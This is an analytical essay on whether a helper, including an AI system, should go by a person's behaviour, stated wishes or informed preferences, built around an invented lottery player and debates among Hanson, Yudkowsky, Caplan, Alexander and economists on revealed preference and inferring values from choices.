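# Correcting or accepting a person's biased choices: what people truly want and what respect for their agency requires

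## The question and the words it needs

People often act against what they say they want, and they often reason badly when deciding what to do. Anyone who hopes to help such a person has to decide whether to go by what she does or what she says, and whether her errors should affect that choice. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have long argued about this, usually assuming that the helper is a friend, a doctor or a government. Developers of AI systems that act on people's requests now face the same decision.

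Ana, an invented example, buys five lottery tickets every Friday at 2 dollars each. A ticket has one chance in 2 million of paying 1 million dollars, and there is no other prize. Ana thinks the chance is about one in 200,000. She also says, sincerely, that she would rather save the money.

At the true odds, a ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so Ana can expect to get back 130 of the 520 dollars she spends each year. At the odds she believes in, a ticket is worth 5 dollars, so it looks like a bargain to her. She can still want to save without contradicting herself, because even by her own figures she will almost certainly win nothing this year, and she would like some money she can count on.

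### What might be going wrong

Psychologists use "bias" for many different things, as Hahn and Harris (2014) observe at the start of their survey. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias*, concludes that these uses share the idea of a systematic departure from a norm or standard. A coin, for example, is biased by comparison with a fair coin. So a bias in reasoning or choice is a systematic tendency to depart from some standard, and it helps to state which one. If Ana regularly overrates her chances, her estimates are biased against the true odds, but she may still follow her own plans. Her conduct is biased against her plan if she regularly spends on Friday what she meant to save, and this can happen even when her estimates are accurate.

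A mistake is a choice that fails to serve the chooser's own aims. Ana's lottery tickets are not a mistake just because her brother finds lotteries vulgar. A biased choice is not always a mistake either. Suppose Ana overestimates her odds of winning, but buys tickets because she enjoys daydreaming about the draw, and would enjoy it just as much if she knew the true odds. The purchase still gets her what she bought it for.

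Real players seem to buy lottery tickets partly because of bias and partly for other reasons. Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, combined natural experiments in state-run lotteries with a nationally representative survey. Sales responded more to the expected value of the jackpot than to the ticket price, and did not respond to changes in the second prize. This is consistent with probability weighting, in which people treat a chance as larger or smaller than it is. In the survey, spending was strongly associated with innumeracy, poor statistical reasoning and other proxies for bias. Lockwood and colleagues use these associations to predict that unbiased Americans would spend 43% less on lotteries, and they attribute the remaining demand to other things, such as entertainment or the pleasure of anticipation.

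The 43% is a regression prediction; no one has tested it by correcting players' innumeracy and then counting the tickets they bought. It is also a figure for players in general, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show whether Ana's purchases are errors, entertainment or some of each.

Three kinds of preference come up when people try to say what Ana is after. Her revealed preference is the ranking of options that her actual choices imply, and it puts tickets above savings. Her stated wish, what she sincerely says she wants, puts savings above tickets. Her informed preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, and so far nobody knows what that is. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2003), in *Constructing volition*, used "volition" in nearly this sense, for the decision a person would make with perfect information, and he carried the idea into *Coherent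 Extrapolated Volition* (2004), his account of what an AI should aim at.)

The gap between Ana's words and her purchases may have nothing to do with odds. Akrasia, often translated as weakness of will, is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Ana is akratic if she stands at the counter thinking "I should keep this money" and hands it over. Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now, which makes a person reverse her earlier plans. A present-biased Ana prefers saving on Sunday, when the next draw is five days off, but prefers the ticket on Friday, when it is in front of her. Akrasia and present bias can look identical from outside, but a present-biased Ana may sincerely judge on Friday that the ticket is the better choice and return to her old view by Sunday. In that case, she never acts against the judgement she holds at the time.

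She might also be deceiving someone. *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* (2019) argues that whenever people hypocritically profess one thing and do another, they are either deceiving others about their sincerity or lacking the will to act on a sincere belief. By stipulation, Ana isn't lying to anyone, but she could still be deceiving herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes self-deception, at a minimum, as seeming to acquire and keep a false belief against the evidence because of some motive. Ana could believe that she wants to save because she likes to think of herself as thrifty. Her sincerity doesn't rule this out, and most of the difficulties discussed below come from that possibility.

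### Wanting, welfare and respect

What Ana wants is a matter of psychology, what is good for her is a matter of welfare, and what other people may do about her tickets is a matter of respect. People mix these up in everyday talk. Someone who says "She obviously wants the tickets, so leave her alone" draws a conclusion about respect from a claim about psychology, and someone who says "she'd be better off without them, so she can't really want them" draws a conclusion about psychology from a claim about welfare.

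Even if Ana wants to save more than she wants to play, saving might still be worse for her. The Friday ticket could be the best moment of a dull week, and she could end up lending the savings to a cousin who never repays her. Some people define a person's good as the satisfaction of her preferences, but that doesn't settle what is good for her until someone decides which preferences count and how to add them up. Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* compares a simple life, in which a person has few preferences and satisfies most of them, with the life of an urban professional who satisfies many more preferences but a smaller share of them. It argues that utility theory gives no way to tell which life is better, or even to count preferences. It isn't clear how to add up Ana's preferences either, since she satisfies a small one fifty-two times a year and frustrates a larger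 one all year long.

Even if saving would be better for Ana, it doesn't follow that she wants to save, since people want many things that are bad for them. It is also harder than it sounds to establish that saving would be better for her. In the model that Lockwood and colleagues built from their data, the current multi-state lotteries raise welfare but may harm heavy spenders. Lockwood told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that most economists are very uncertain whether lotteries are beneficial at all. He also reported that most consumers, unlike Ana, do not regard buying a ticket as a mistake. So evidence that people are biased has not been enough on its own to settle what is good for them.

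Agency is a person's capacity to form aims, reason about them and act on them. Autonomy is governing one's own life. On some accounts, Ana is autonomous if she has the final say over her money, so her brother violates her autonomy if he hides her purse on Friday, whatever his reasons. On others, she is autonomous if she lives by her own deep commitments. If thrift is one of them, her brother might be protecting her autonomy by keeping her from the counter.

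Paternalism is interfering with a person, or steering her, for her own good and without her agreement. It is soft when it applies only to choices that are not fully voluntary, and hard otherwise. If Ana's brother stops her at the shop door until she has heard the true odds, because he thinks a choice based on a false belief isn't fully voluntary, that is soft paternalism. If she hears and understands the odds, still wants her tickets, and he still blocks the door, it is hard. If she asks him on Sunday to hold her cash until Saturday, holding it is not paternalism, because she agreed to it. But if she asks for the cash back on Friday, he has to decide which request counts as her agreement.

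An answer about respect doesn't settle the other matters either. The brother can accept that the decision is Ana's and still believe that she is wasting her money, or that in some sense she doesn't want the tickets.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2003

In July 2003 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-deception on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people interested in the long-run future of technology. Their test case was altruism. In *Re: Why Does Self-Discovery Require a Journey?*, Hanson (2003) wrote that most people believe they want to do good for their group, but that this belief is isolated and affects little beyond what they say and some of what others see them do.

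A claim like that requires some way of finding out what people "really" want. Hanson offered two classic tests. The first is what makes people happy. The second is what they would choose if they were informed briefly and in private, where there is no audience, with evidence that would typically persuade a neutral observer. For Ana, the first test means comparing how happy she is in weeks with and without tickets. The second means showing her the true odds when she is alone and seeing what she does next Friday. The tests could give different answers, since she might stop buying tickets after learning the odds and be less happy as a result.

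Yudkowsky thought neither test adequate as a theory of what people want, though he considered informed choice the closer of the two. He also expected informed choice to give the opposite result, with most people choosing the good of the group or feeling guilty if they didn't. He argued that there is no such thing as a *briefly* informed choice when the information would overturn a person's whole system of beliefs, because one would have to work out how the person would change in response and what she would then think of those changes. Hanson agreed about the guilt but doubted that it showed where people's wants would end up. On brief information, he answered that he was limiting himself to what people have observed, which includes how others behave when briefly informed but not what someone would choose when fully informed and after such an upheaval.

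I think this part of the argument goes to Hanson on evidence and to Yudkowsky on scope.

One can actually try a brief private disclosure with Ana, and it is probably enough for a lottery ticket, but it would be a poor test for someone whose error affects everything she believes.

They then reached what Hanson called the heart of the dispute. Yudkowsky had written that people asked what matters most to them will say altruism is the most important part of them, and he asked why he or any friend of theirs should contradict them. He held that the deliberating part of a person may be weak at times but is ultimately in charge, or at least is where he looks to find the "person" he wants to "help". Hanson compared this to the old puzzle of whether a copy of your mind would really be you. Deciding which of a complex, contradictory person's preferences are "real" is partly a matter of definition or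 choice, and someone who simply declares that choice without giving a criterion leaves nothing further to discuss.

Yudkowsky's sentence contains two claims. The first, that deliberation is in charge, is factual, and Ana's case is a problem for it because her deliberation loses every Friday. The second, that helpers should look to a person's deliberation, is a policy, and it could be right even if deliberation loses every time. He also relied on this policy in a later post. *[SEQ RERUN] Self-deception* summarizes that post as saying that when part of a person says it wants to become more rational, others can ally with that part even if weakness of will makes her act otherwise. But the policy needs a reason, which is what Hanson was asking for, and anyone who calls the Friday purchases the real Ana needs one too.

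Scott Alexander later made the symmetry explicit in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*. One can say that a drinker really wants to stop but unconscious forces hijack his actions, or that he really wants to drink but his conscious mind misreports what he wants. Both descriptions fit everything he says and does, and they differ only in which preference they call "real". Alexander sided with the conscious mind because it is potentially rational, informed by morality and capable of experience. These are reasons to care about one part of a person more than another, and observing the drinker would not supply them.

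Hanson's best-known example from the thread is a company that keeps polluting while its publicity denies it. He asked when anyone would say that this company "really wants" not to pollute. Hardly anyone would believe the publicity department, and by implication Ana's talk of saving deserves no more credit. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't use "want" of a corporation, and that the company was simply lying, not deceiving itself. Hanson maintained that organisations can behave very much like self-deceiving individuals. Still, the case for dismissing Ana's stated wish is weaker than the case for dismissing the company's, because press releases are written for outsiders, whereas people also work on their habits in private. Alexander, for example, reports trying techniques against procrastination without telling anyone. That counts against the idea that such wishes are merely for show, though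 a person who has fooled herself would presumably do the same.

Hanson's other example is harder to dismiss. People buy foreign goods and hire foreign workers, but may then favour banning both when they vote. He asked which of these selves political outcomes should follow. The rule "go by what they do" doesn't settle this, because voting is also something people do.

Three days later, in *The End of Hypocrisy?* (2003), Hanson wrote that the thread had become a largely fruitless discussion of what "want" should mean, alongside a slower and potentially fruitful one about whether people ought to be given what they actually want or what they claim to want. On the second question, he added that people's ideals seem to vary more than their actions and to be less consistent, and that some people's ideals include racial purity or uncompromising revenge on old enemies. It is easy to side with what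 Ana says she wants because her ideal is a savings account. But if a man sincerely said he ought to avenge his family and never acted on it, few friends would offer to help him overcome his weakness of will.

### Three ways to respond to Ana

One response is to accept Ana's behaviour. Some people do so because they think what a person does settles what she wants, so Ana wants the tickets she buys, whatever she says about saving. Others think buying the tickets is a mistake but leave her alone because it is her money.

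Another response is to correct the behaviour. The helper tries to bring Ana's conduct into line with her stated wish, or with a guess at her informed preference. Her brother does this when he holds her cash at her request, and so does a state that bans lotteries. The helper must be able to defend the choice of target, because the two can conflict. If Ana would go on playing after learning the odds, her informed preference is to play, even though her stated wish is to stop.

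The remaining response is to inform Ana and leave the decision to her. Her brother tells her that the chance is one in 2 million, makes sure she has understood, and doesn't press her further. This corrects the false belief without anyone having to decide whether buying or saving is what she truly wants. It works best if the false belief was the only problem. If Ana already knows the odds, buys the tickets anyway and still says on Sunday that she would rather have saved the money, her brother has no false belief to correct.

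## The argument that behaviour shows what people really want

If Ana goes on spending her 10 dollars every Friday after learning the odds, her brother might decide to stop taking her Sunday regrets seriously. The argument for doing so goes like this:

- People choose whichever of the options open to them they want most.
- Ana could have kept the 10 dollars.
- Saying that she wishes she had kept it costs her nothing and makes her look sensible, so it is weak evidence that she means it.
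- Therefore Ana really wants the tickets more than the savings.

The premises about choice and ability imply the conclusion by themselves. The premise about cheap talk is meant to answer the obvious objection that Ana denies the conclusion every Sunday.

### Caplan on mental illness

The economist Bryan Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, applied this argument to people whom almost everyone regards as unable to help themselves. He built on the work of the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who had argued for over 40 years that mental illness is a "myth". Szasz accepted that some people behave very strangely, but he held that psychiatrists who diagnose them present an ethical judgement as a medical one. If the argument works for alcoholics and people with delusions, it should work easily for Ana.

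Caplan's framework comes from the economics of consumer choice, in which a person might not buy something because she can't afford it (a constraint) or because she would rather have something else (a preference). He models physical illness as a tighter constraint. Flu, for example, reduces how far a person can walk in a day, and paralysis reduces it to zero. He argues that most mental illness changes only what people want, not what they can do. On this view, alcoholism is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a strong dislike of work combined with a taste for variety. He remarks that no one accuses a boy with ADHD of forgetting to play video games. Few people share or approve of such preferences, and they can wreck a life, but they can still be consistent. For example, a man breaks no rule of choice theory if he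 ranks whiskey above his job and his job above his marriage, and acts on that ranking every day.

For unclear cases, Caplan proposes the Gun-to-the-Head Test, which checks whether a change in incentives would change the behaviour. If an alcoholic would stop drinking with a gun to his head, Caplan concludes that he was able to stop all along and that his drinking is a preference. A paralysed man, by contrast, could not walk even at gunpoint. If someone doesn't change his behaviour under such a threat, Caplan thinks it highly likely, but not certain, that he can't.

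His evidence comes from milder incentives. He cites research finding that consumption of hard drugs is quite sensitive to price. He also cites "contingency management", which rewards people for abstaining, and reports that a high percentage of heavy users of alcohol and drugs will quit abruptly for a moderate sum. Some psychiatric hospitals pay patients for good behaviour in tokens exchangeable for things like snacks and magazines. Under these schemes, patients wash more, threaten people less and even talk less about their delusions.

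Caplan takes this last result to mean that many delusions are partly chosen, because people have preferences about what to believe. His main case is the mathematician John Nash, who was diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia and compared rejecting his delusions to using willpower on a diet. Nash also learned to act normally to get out of hospital. Caplan argues that someone whose brain forced him to believe he was godlike would have expected to walk out whenever he liked. He makes an exception for hallucinations, since people generally can't choose what they see and hear, though he doubts many reports of them.

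The evidence on delusions is weaker than the evidence on drinking, because a patient can stop talking about a belief without giving it up. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, a 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote that he firmly believes Greenland is in the northern hemisphere, but would say it was in the southern if someone threatened him with old-fashioned electroshock. Nash's scheming does show that he knew who could release him from the hospital, but he could have known that and still been unable to give up his delusions.

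### Regret and ideals as display

According to Caplan, alcoholics say they want to stop drinking because expressing regret is an excellent way to deflect social and legal sanctions. In a passage quoted in Alexander's *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, Caplan imagines a man who has lost his wife and children through drink. People pity the man if he says he was a fool, but they are horrified if he says he likes Jack Daniels better than his family. He can keep drinking either way, so he has a reason to say he was a fool even if he doesn't believe it.

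The argument is right about the evidence. When a drinker says he wants to stop, his statement is very weak evidence that he does if drinkers who don't want to stop would say the same. But it doesn't follow that he is lying. Guilty and innocent defendants both plead innocence, and no one infers from this that all defendants are guilty.

Caplan's drunk knows that he isn't sorry, but Hanson's theory, in his 2003 exchange with Yudkowsky, doesn't require anyone to lie. Hanson thought people have evolved to espouse high ideals while following them mainly under social pressure, and to deceive themselves well enough that they usually don't notice the difference. Yudkowsky objected that people die saving unrelated children. Hanson answered that this is pretty rare, and rarer still when the rescuers know that they will die and that nobody will think better of them for it.

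Hanson then considered how people might become less hypocritical, and came up with three routes:

- **Preaching.** Someone can point out to people that they fall short of their ideals. People have tried this for a very long time, and self-deception seems robust against it. An evolutionary explanation of self-deception might make the preaching work better, but Hanson saw little sign of this in the behaviour of those who understand the subject best.
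- **Transparency.** Social pressure might work better if people could see more of what others do, as they could in small tribes, or perhaps even read each other's thoughts. But he suspected that on some issues social pressure makes hypocrisy worse.
- **A more totalitarian democracy.** A single vote has almost no effect on the voter's life apart from its effect on her self-image, so people tend to vote for their ideals. The more behaviour a democracy dictates, the more people might have to live by the ideals they share. Competition between nations could limit this if some ideals make a nation lose, though it would limit a democratic world government less.

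He left open whether less hypocrisy would be good, and whether people would become less hypocritical by behaving better or by lowering their ideals.

The remark about voting raises a problem for the view that ideals are mostly for show. Ballots are secret, so a voter who cared only about her reputation could praise the ideal in public and vote for her own interests. Hanson answers that people who vote for the ideal do so to please themselves, by confirming their picture of who they are. But wanting to be a certain kind of person when nobody is watching is still a want. People who act on an ideal only when it requires almost no sacrifice may care about it a little rather than just pretend to care.

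### The Cynic and the Naive

Alexander first argued against views of this kind in 2009, in the post that quotes Caplan's example of a drunk. There he compared two descriptions of a drinker, which he called the Cynic's Theory of akrasia, on which the man really wants to drink, and the Naive Theory, on which he really wants to stop. In both theories, the conscious mind determines what the man says and the unconscious mind determines what he does, so they differ only over which part to sympathise with.

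One of his examples is a wealthy liberal who belongs to many environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation. She can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling SUV, and she is usually too lazy to sort her recycling. A Naive theorist would say that she really cares about the environment but keeps giving in to laziness and comfort. A Cynic would say that she really cares about comfort and has convinced herself otherwise. Both expect her to renew her memberships and keep driving, but they would disagree about a government ban on SUVs. The Naive theorist would say that the ban helps her live by her values, while the Cynic would say that it takes away something she values for the sake of something she only professes to value.

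However, she may not be conflicted. Her own car makes almost no difference to the environment, while a conservation programme that everyone pays for could make a large one, so she can consistently want the programme and keep the car. The same may be true of Hanson's voters, who buy foreign goods but favour a ban. In such cases, what people say and what they do concern different choices, so a mismatch between them isn't evidence of insincerity.

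Alexander's equivalence also depends on the speaker believing what she says. Caplan's drunk, as described, knows that he prefers whiskey and is hiding it. That is an extra fact about him, which a friend might discover by overhearing what he says to other drinkers. So the Cynic's Theory can mean that people are lying, which could be false, or that they are deceiving themselves, in which case Alexander is right that the Naive Theory describes the same situation. Alexander argued against the claim of lying from his own experience, saying that he never consciously thinks that he prefers browsing Reddit to studying and had better hide it. He admitted that he could be lying about this too, and that the point would persuade only readers who had noticed the same thing in themselves.

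### Can't and won't

In 2015 Alexander challenged the distinction between preferences and constraints. He described Alice, who can't concentrate, often calls in sick because she has no energy, and spends her evenings in bed. Her psychiatrist diagnoses ADHD and depression. Bob is an executive who works 14-hour days and trains for the Boston Marathon, but this week he has the flu, so he also can't concentrate, misses work and lies in bed. Caplan's theory attributes Alice's week to preference and Bob's to constraint, even though they look the same and both people wish they were up and working. Alexander concluded that Caplan was classifying the two cases by his own assumptions about what caused them.

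He added a stranger case, in which someone secretly implants a machine in you that releases interferon, a hepatitis drug known for causing depression. A daily antidote keeps you as active as ever until you run out and stay in bed. You now prefer lying in bed, but you also lack a resource that would get you up.

Caplan replied in early 2020 with *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*. He said that flu makes him less keen to lift weights and also reduces the maximum he can bench press, which he had checked. He accepted that some cases are hard to classify but thought they were few. He also insisted that anyone who does something either wanted to or had to.

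In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), Alexander replied that people who complain about the flu mind feeling too ill to work or do anything they enjoy, rather than being able to bench-press less. Caplan's test would count most of that as preference. Alexander had once had a form of shingles with no visible rash, which made him scratch himself constantly. At gunpoint he would have sat on his hands and suffered quietly, so the test would classify shingles as a new preference for scratching, and likewise a migraine as a preference for lying in a dark room and groaning.

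Alexander's later *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* tries to show that the two categories have no sharp line between them. In his example, a runner who normally gives up after 5 km meets a demon who threatens to kill him unless he keeps going. With enormous effort he gets to 6 km, then 7, then 7.1, but no threat can get him to 7.2. The difficulty at 7.1 km is the same kind as the difficulty at 7.2, only slightly smaller.

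This undermines the importance Caplan attaches to his distinction, but doesn't refute the distinction itself, since there is still a furthest point the man can reach. In a companion example, the demon controls the runner's leg nerves with a dimmer switch. At 25% he can just about walk, in extreme pain, and at 24% he can't walk at all. It would be odd to say that his staying put is merely a preference at 25% but an affliction at 24%.

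### The relapsed drinker

Alexander's best example against the claim that such regret is insincere is a man who drinks for years, gets sober, and goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. After a very bad day he binges. He is so ashamed that he attempts suicide, and when he recovers he goes back to his meetings. If he were only pretending to regret his drinking, he would be doing far more than he needed to excuse one night of it.

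One of Caplan's replies was that people offer "I have a disease" as an excuse so casually that they don't experience it as deception, just as they say "I can't come to your party" when they mean they don't want to. This is a good observation about the word "can't", but it doesn't explain three years of meetings. Another reply was that remorse doesn't prove illness, since Judas felt so guilty about betraying Jesus that he hanged himself, and nobody concludes that Judas was sick. This is a fair point about illness, but the example only works if Judas's remorse was genuine, so here Caplan is no longer arguing that the drinker isn't sorry.

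Caplan had gone further in *The Depression Preference*, a post on his blog Bet On It, where he distinguished preferences from meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. People with the gene for disliking cilantro didn't choose it and might be glad to lose it, but they do dislike cilantro. Similarly, Caplan bets that many alcoholics would press a button to get rid of their craving. But he maintains that, given the craving they have, their real preference is to keep drinking.

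Caplan has dropped the premise about cheap talk for those alcoholics. He and Alexander now agree that a drinker can crave alcohol and sincerely wish he didn't, but they disagree about whether the craving should count as his real desire.

Alexander proposed to call preferences that a person endorses "goals" and those she would rather be without "urges". The brain, on his admittedly simplified model, compares the strength of the options and carries out the strongest. He invented some numbers for a drinker with a family to look after:

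| Stage | Pull towards sobriety | Pull towards drinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| Takes an anti-alcoholism drug and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
| Sees a therapist, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 | Drinks |
| Stakes 20,000 dollars on a sober year and reads a book on self-control | 190 | 180 | Stays sober |
| Loses a friend and stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

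Alexander puts the fear of death at 9,999. When that is added to the pull towards sobriety, the man stays sober at every stage, so the gun test gives the same result whether he is untreated or doing everything he can to recover. It would also give the same result for a drinker who had no wish to stop but preferred living to drinking. The test therefore can't show whether a drinker wants to quit.

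The evidence about milder incentives is more informative because it limits how strong the craving can be. If a moderate payment is enough to keep someone sober, then by Caplan's reasoning that person only slightly prefers drinking to staying sober. Such a slight preference gives little reason to think the person doesn't care about sobriety.

### A broken foot and fifty hand-washes

The test works best against the claim that someone can't do something. If Caplan's evidence about prices and payments is right, a heavy drinker who says he literally can't stop is usually wrong, and learning this may help him. Caplan argues that people with extreme preferences can look for better ways to cope. His argument is weaker when he goes from "he could have done otherwise" to "he did what he really wanted".

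A commenter on Alexander's 2009 post mentioned a person with a broken foot who could climb a flight of stairs if someone held a gun to his head. Caplan could answer that a broken foot is still a constraint, since it lowers the man's top running speed. But the gun-to-the-head test would still class his decision to stay downstairs as a preference. In a sense that is correct, because he has weighed the pain against the benefit of being upstairs. Yet no one would infer that he likes being downstairs or that he doesn't want to go up to bed.

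Obsessive hand-washing is a similar but less obvious case. Someone who washes her hands fifty times a day would stop at gunpoint, so by the test she prefers to wash. Another commenter, who rejected Caplan's position overall, suggested that Caplan might explain this as a desire for unusual certainty that her hands are clean, say odds of a million to one where most people are content with a hundred to one. But people with obsessive-compulsive disorder replied that it often isn't like that. One said she had to touch a red dish every time she went out of the back door because of a nagging fear that her mother would otherwise die, though she knew the dish had nothing to do with it. Others described an anxiety that builds until they complete the ritual.

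If that is accurate, the washing is a choice in the same way that staying downstairs is. It is her response to a feeling that she can't turn off, even at gunpoint. Alexander says that Caplan can ignore this only by being a sort of behaviourist, who counts what people do and disregards what they say they feel. Caplan rejects the label in Bet On It's *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, where he says that the real behaviourists are those who can't imagine that people do weird things because they genuinely want to. Some people do, and the drinker who says that he likes his life and wants to be left alone may well be one. But the woman with the red dish says that she doesn't want to do it, so Caplan needs a reason to overrule her.

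Caplan also replies that the timing differs. A diabetic may get better under pressure, but only over months, while a drinker can stop drinking the moment his wife threatens divorce. Caplan takes the instant response as a sign that the drinking is a choice. It is, but so is scratching for a man with shingles, who can also stop instantly even though his illness makes him itch.

### Where the disagreement lies

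Most of the dispute comes down to the premise that people choose what they want most. If "want most" just means whichever motive wins at the time, then the premise is close to true by definition, and Ana did want the tickets most on Friday. But that says nothing about which of her wants is the real one. If "want most" means what she really wants, all things considered, then the premise assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. The other premises can't make up the difference. Ana could have kept her money, and she could be fooling herself about wanting to save, but neither fact makes the ticket her real preference. (Whether more observations of her behaviour could ever settle it is a formal question, and the next section takes it up.)

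Caplan's best argument for siding with behaviour is that the alternative has awkward implications. In 1960, he says, most gay people would gladly have pressed a button to become straight, and many gay teenagers might press it even today. If a person's real preference is the one they endorse, then it seems that these people really wanted to be straight and that their attraction to their own sex was an affliction. Alexander admits that his distinction between goals and urges has this problem. He also mentions a person of normal weight who wishes she were as thin as a supermodel, and whose ordinary hunger would count as an unwelcome urge.

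This suggests a better version of the premise about cheap talk. The gay teenager's wish is sincere, and he may not be deceiving himself about it, but he has it largely because of how other people treat him and might lose it if they treated him better. We could also ask whether Ana would still want to save if her family didn't sneer at lotteries.

The opposite policy, always siding with what people endorse, also requires deciding which moment's endorsement counts. In *Scott Alexander on human decision-making*, the economist Arnold Kling imagines waking up with a hangover and resolving never to get drunk again, then going to a party and preferring another drink to keeping the resolution. He asks whether he should seek treatment for the wish to drink and whether someone else should push him into treatment, and says he sees no simple answer.

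## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a want from a mistake

Even if Ana's brother watched everything she did for years, he couldn't tell from her behaviour alone whether she wants the tickets or buys them by mistake.

To see why, simplify her lottery. A ticket costs 1 unit of value, meaning whatever Ana could otherwise have got for the money, and the true chance of winning is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. Assume that she multiplies the chance she believes in by the value she puts on the prize, and buys if the result is more than 1. Here are two women who would both buy:

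| | Chance she believes in | Value of the prize to her | What the ticket seems worth | What it is worth to her at the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken Ana | 0.001 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Keen Ana | 0.00001 | 200,000 | 2 | 2 |

Mistaken Ana thinks her chance is a hundred times better than it is, and should stop buying once someone corrects her. Keen Ana has the odds right and should carry on. Changing the price wouldn't show the brother which Ana he is dealing with, since both would keep buying until a ticket cost more than 2.

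He could instead offer the same prize for ten heads in a row with a fair coin and charge 10 units to play. Both women know that the chance of winning is 1 in 1,024. The bet is worth about 2 units to mistaken Ana, so she would decline, and about 195 to keen Ana, so she would accept.

But this works only if the value of the prize doesn't depend on how she wins it. Imagine a proud Ana who knows the lottery odds. She would love to be the woman on her street who won the draw, so she values winning the lottery at 200,000 but the same money from her brother's coin at only 2,000. She buys lottery tickets and turns down the coin bet, exactly as mistaken Ana does. Most people would find proud Ana unlikely, and they may be right, but her brother has to assume that the real Ana isn't like her. He would still need that assumption if he offered her more bets, because each would add another way of winning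 that she might care about.

He could also tell Ana the true odds and see whether she stops, which is Hanson's test of brief private information. If she had been mistaken about the odds, she would stop. But she might also stop if she had always roughly known the odds and bought tickets for the daydream, and hearing the figure spoiled it. If he takes her stopping as proof that she had been mistaken, he is assuming that the news changed her beliefs rather than her enjoyment.

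### Wei Dai's objection

In September 2003 the computer engineer Wei Dai raised the general form of this problem with Yudkowsky, who had proposed working out a person's "volition" by replacing her probabilities with accurate ones. Wei Dai pointed out that for any set of values and probabilities, infinitely many other sets rank all choices the same way. People who differed only in which of these sets they had would behave identically in every possible situation. So, he argued, there is no objective method for splitting someone's preferences into values and beliefs and then correcting the beliefs.

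One way to build such a set is to divide the probability of some event by 100 and multiply the value of everything that would happen in that event by 100. This change, which turns mistaken Ana into keen Ana, leaves the products of probability and value the same, and so the ranking of choices stays the same too. The other probabilities have to change slightly so that the total is still one, and their values change to compensate.

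Yudkowsky said he hadn't looked into the result, and his first thought was that the sets might differ only in harmless ways, such as every value being doubled, which changes neither what a person chooses nor what she would choose if informed. But mistaken Ana and keen Ana would make opposite choices if informed. He also pointed out that observers can't attribute just any beliefs to a person, because psychologists know a fair amount about how people misjudge probabilities. For example, people sometimes rate two things happening together as more likely than one of them happening at all. This narrows the options, but it relies on evidence beyond Ana's choices.

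Economists still work under the same limit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and machine-learning researchers use to infer what people want from what they do over time. Researchers cannot recover both preferences and beliefs from choices without further restrictions, so they have to hold one fixed to estimate the other.

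### What choices reveal about welfare

The economists Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), argue that no amount of data about choices can settle what makes a person better off, even if she is perfectly rational, because her well-being may depend on the options she turns down as well as the one she takes. Their deliberately extreme example is someone who would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option. If she could have cake instead, she would always choose the cake, because dying when she could have avoided it would be the worst outcome. Her choices would therefore never reveal that she would rather have had no choice. We rely on common sense, rather than choice data, to conclude that nobody is like this.

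A more realistic example is someone who picks candy over an apple whenever she has the choice, but would be better off if there were only apples, because the candy tempts her. She may not avoid candy even when she can, either because she hates admitting that she is weak or because she wrongly expects to resist. Kőszegi and Rabin say that these two explanations can't be told apart in simple settings, though only the second involves a mistake. Similarly, Ana might keep visiting the shop that sells lottery tickets and still be better off if it stopped selling them.

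They are more optimistic about what choices can show once an observer makes sensible assumptions. Consider someone who can take either of two bets on a fair coin:

- a bet that pays 120 dollars on heads and 90 on tails
- a bet that pays 85 dollars on heads and 120 on tails

Before seeing any tosses, a woman betting on a coin picks the bet with the higher total payout. After three heads in a row she switches to the other bet, and after three tails she makes the opposite error. If she values money equally regardless of earlier tosses, she must believe that tails is "due" after a run of heads, which is the gambler's fallacy.

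Knowing this lets us work out other things about her. Suppose that after three heads she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She expects tails, so she is choosing four oranges over five apples, and presumably she likes oranges better. An observer who insisted that she was reasoning correctly would have missed this.

Addiction researchers have used a similar method on real choices. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment by Giordano and colleagues (2002), who asked long-time heroin addicts how much they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute at a set time in the future. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those in withdrawal, although they were all choosing for the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even experienced addicts underestimate cravings they aren't currently feeling.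 That is the natural reading, but the offers alone fit equally well if addicts in withdrawal overestimate how strong their future cravings will be.

Someone could deny that the gambler is mistaken by saying that she just enjoys betting on tails after three heads. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that this would explain all of her choices. They prefer the gambler's fallacy because it is a general theory that predicts her choices in advance, whereas we would have to invent the special taste for tails after seeing what she chose. This is a good reason for a forecaster to explain her behaviour by the fallacy. But a helper also has to know what she wants, and it is less clear that he can learn this from the simplest or most general theory.

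### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) extended the problem from false beliefs to every kind of irrationality. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning concerned with inferring a person's goals from her behaviour.

One model divides a person into a reward function and a planner. Her reward function, R, scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it. Her planner, p, is everything that turns a reward function into behaviour, including all her reasoning, ignorance and biases. Applying p to R gives her policy, p(R) = π, which is what she would do in each situation.

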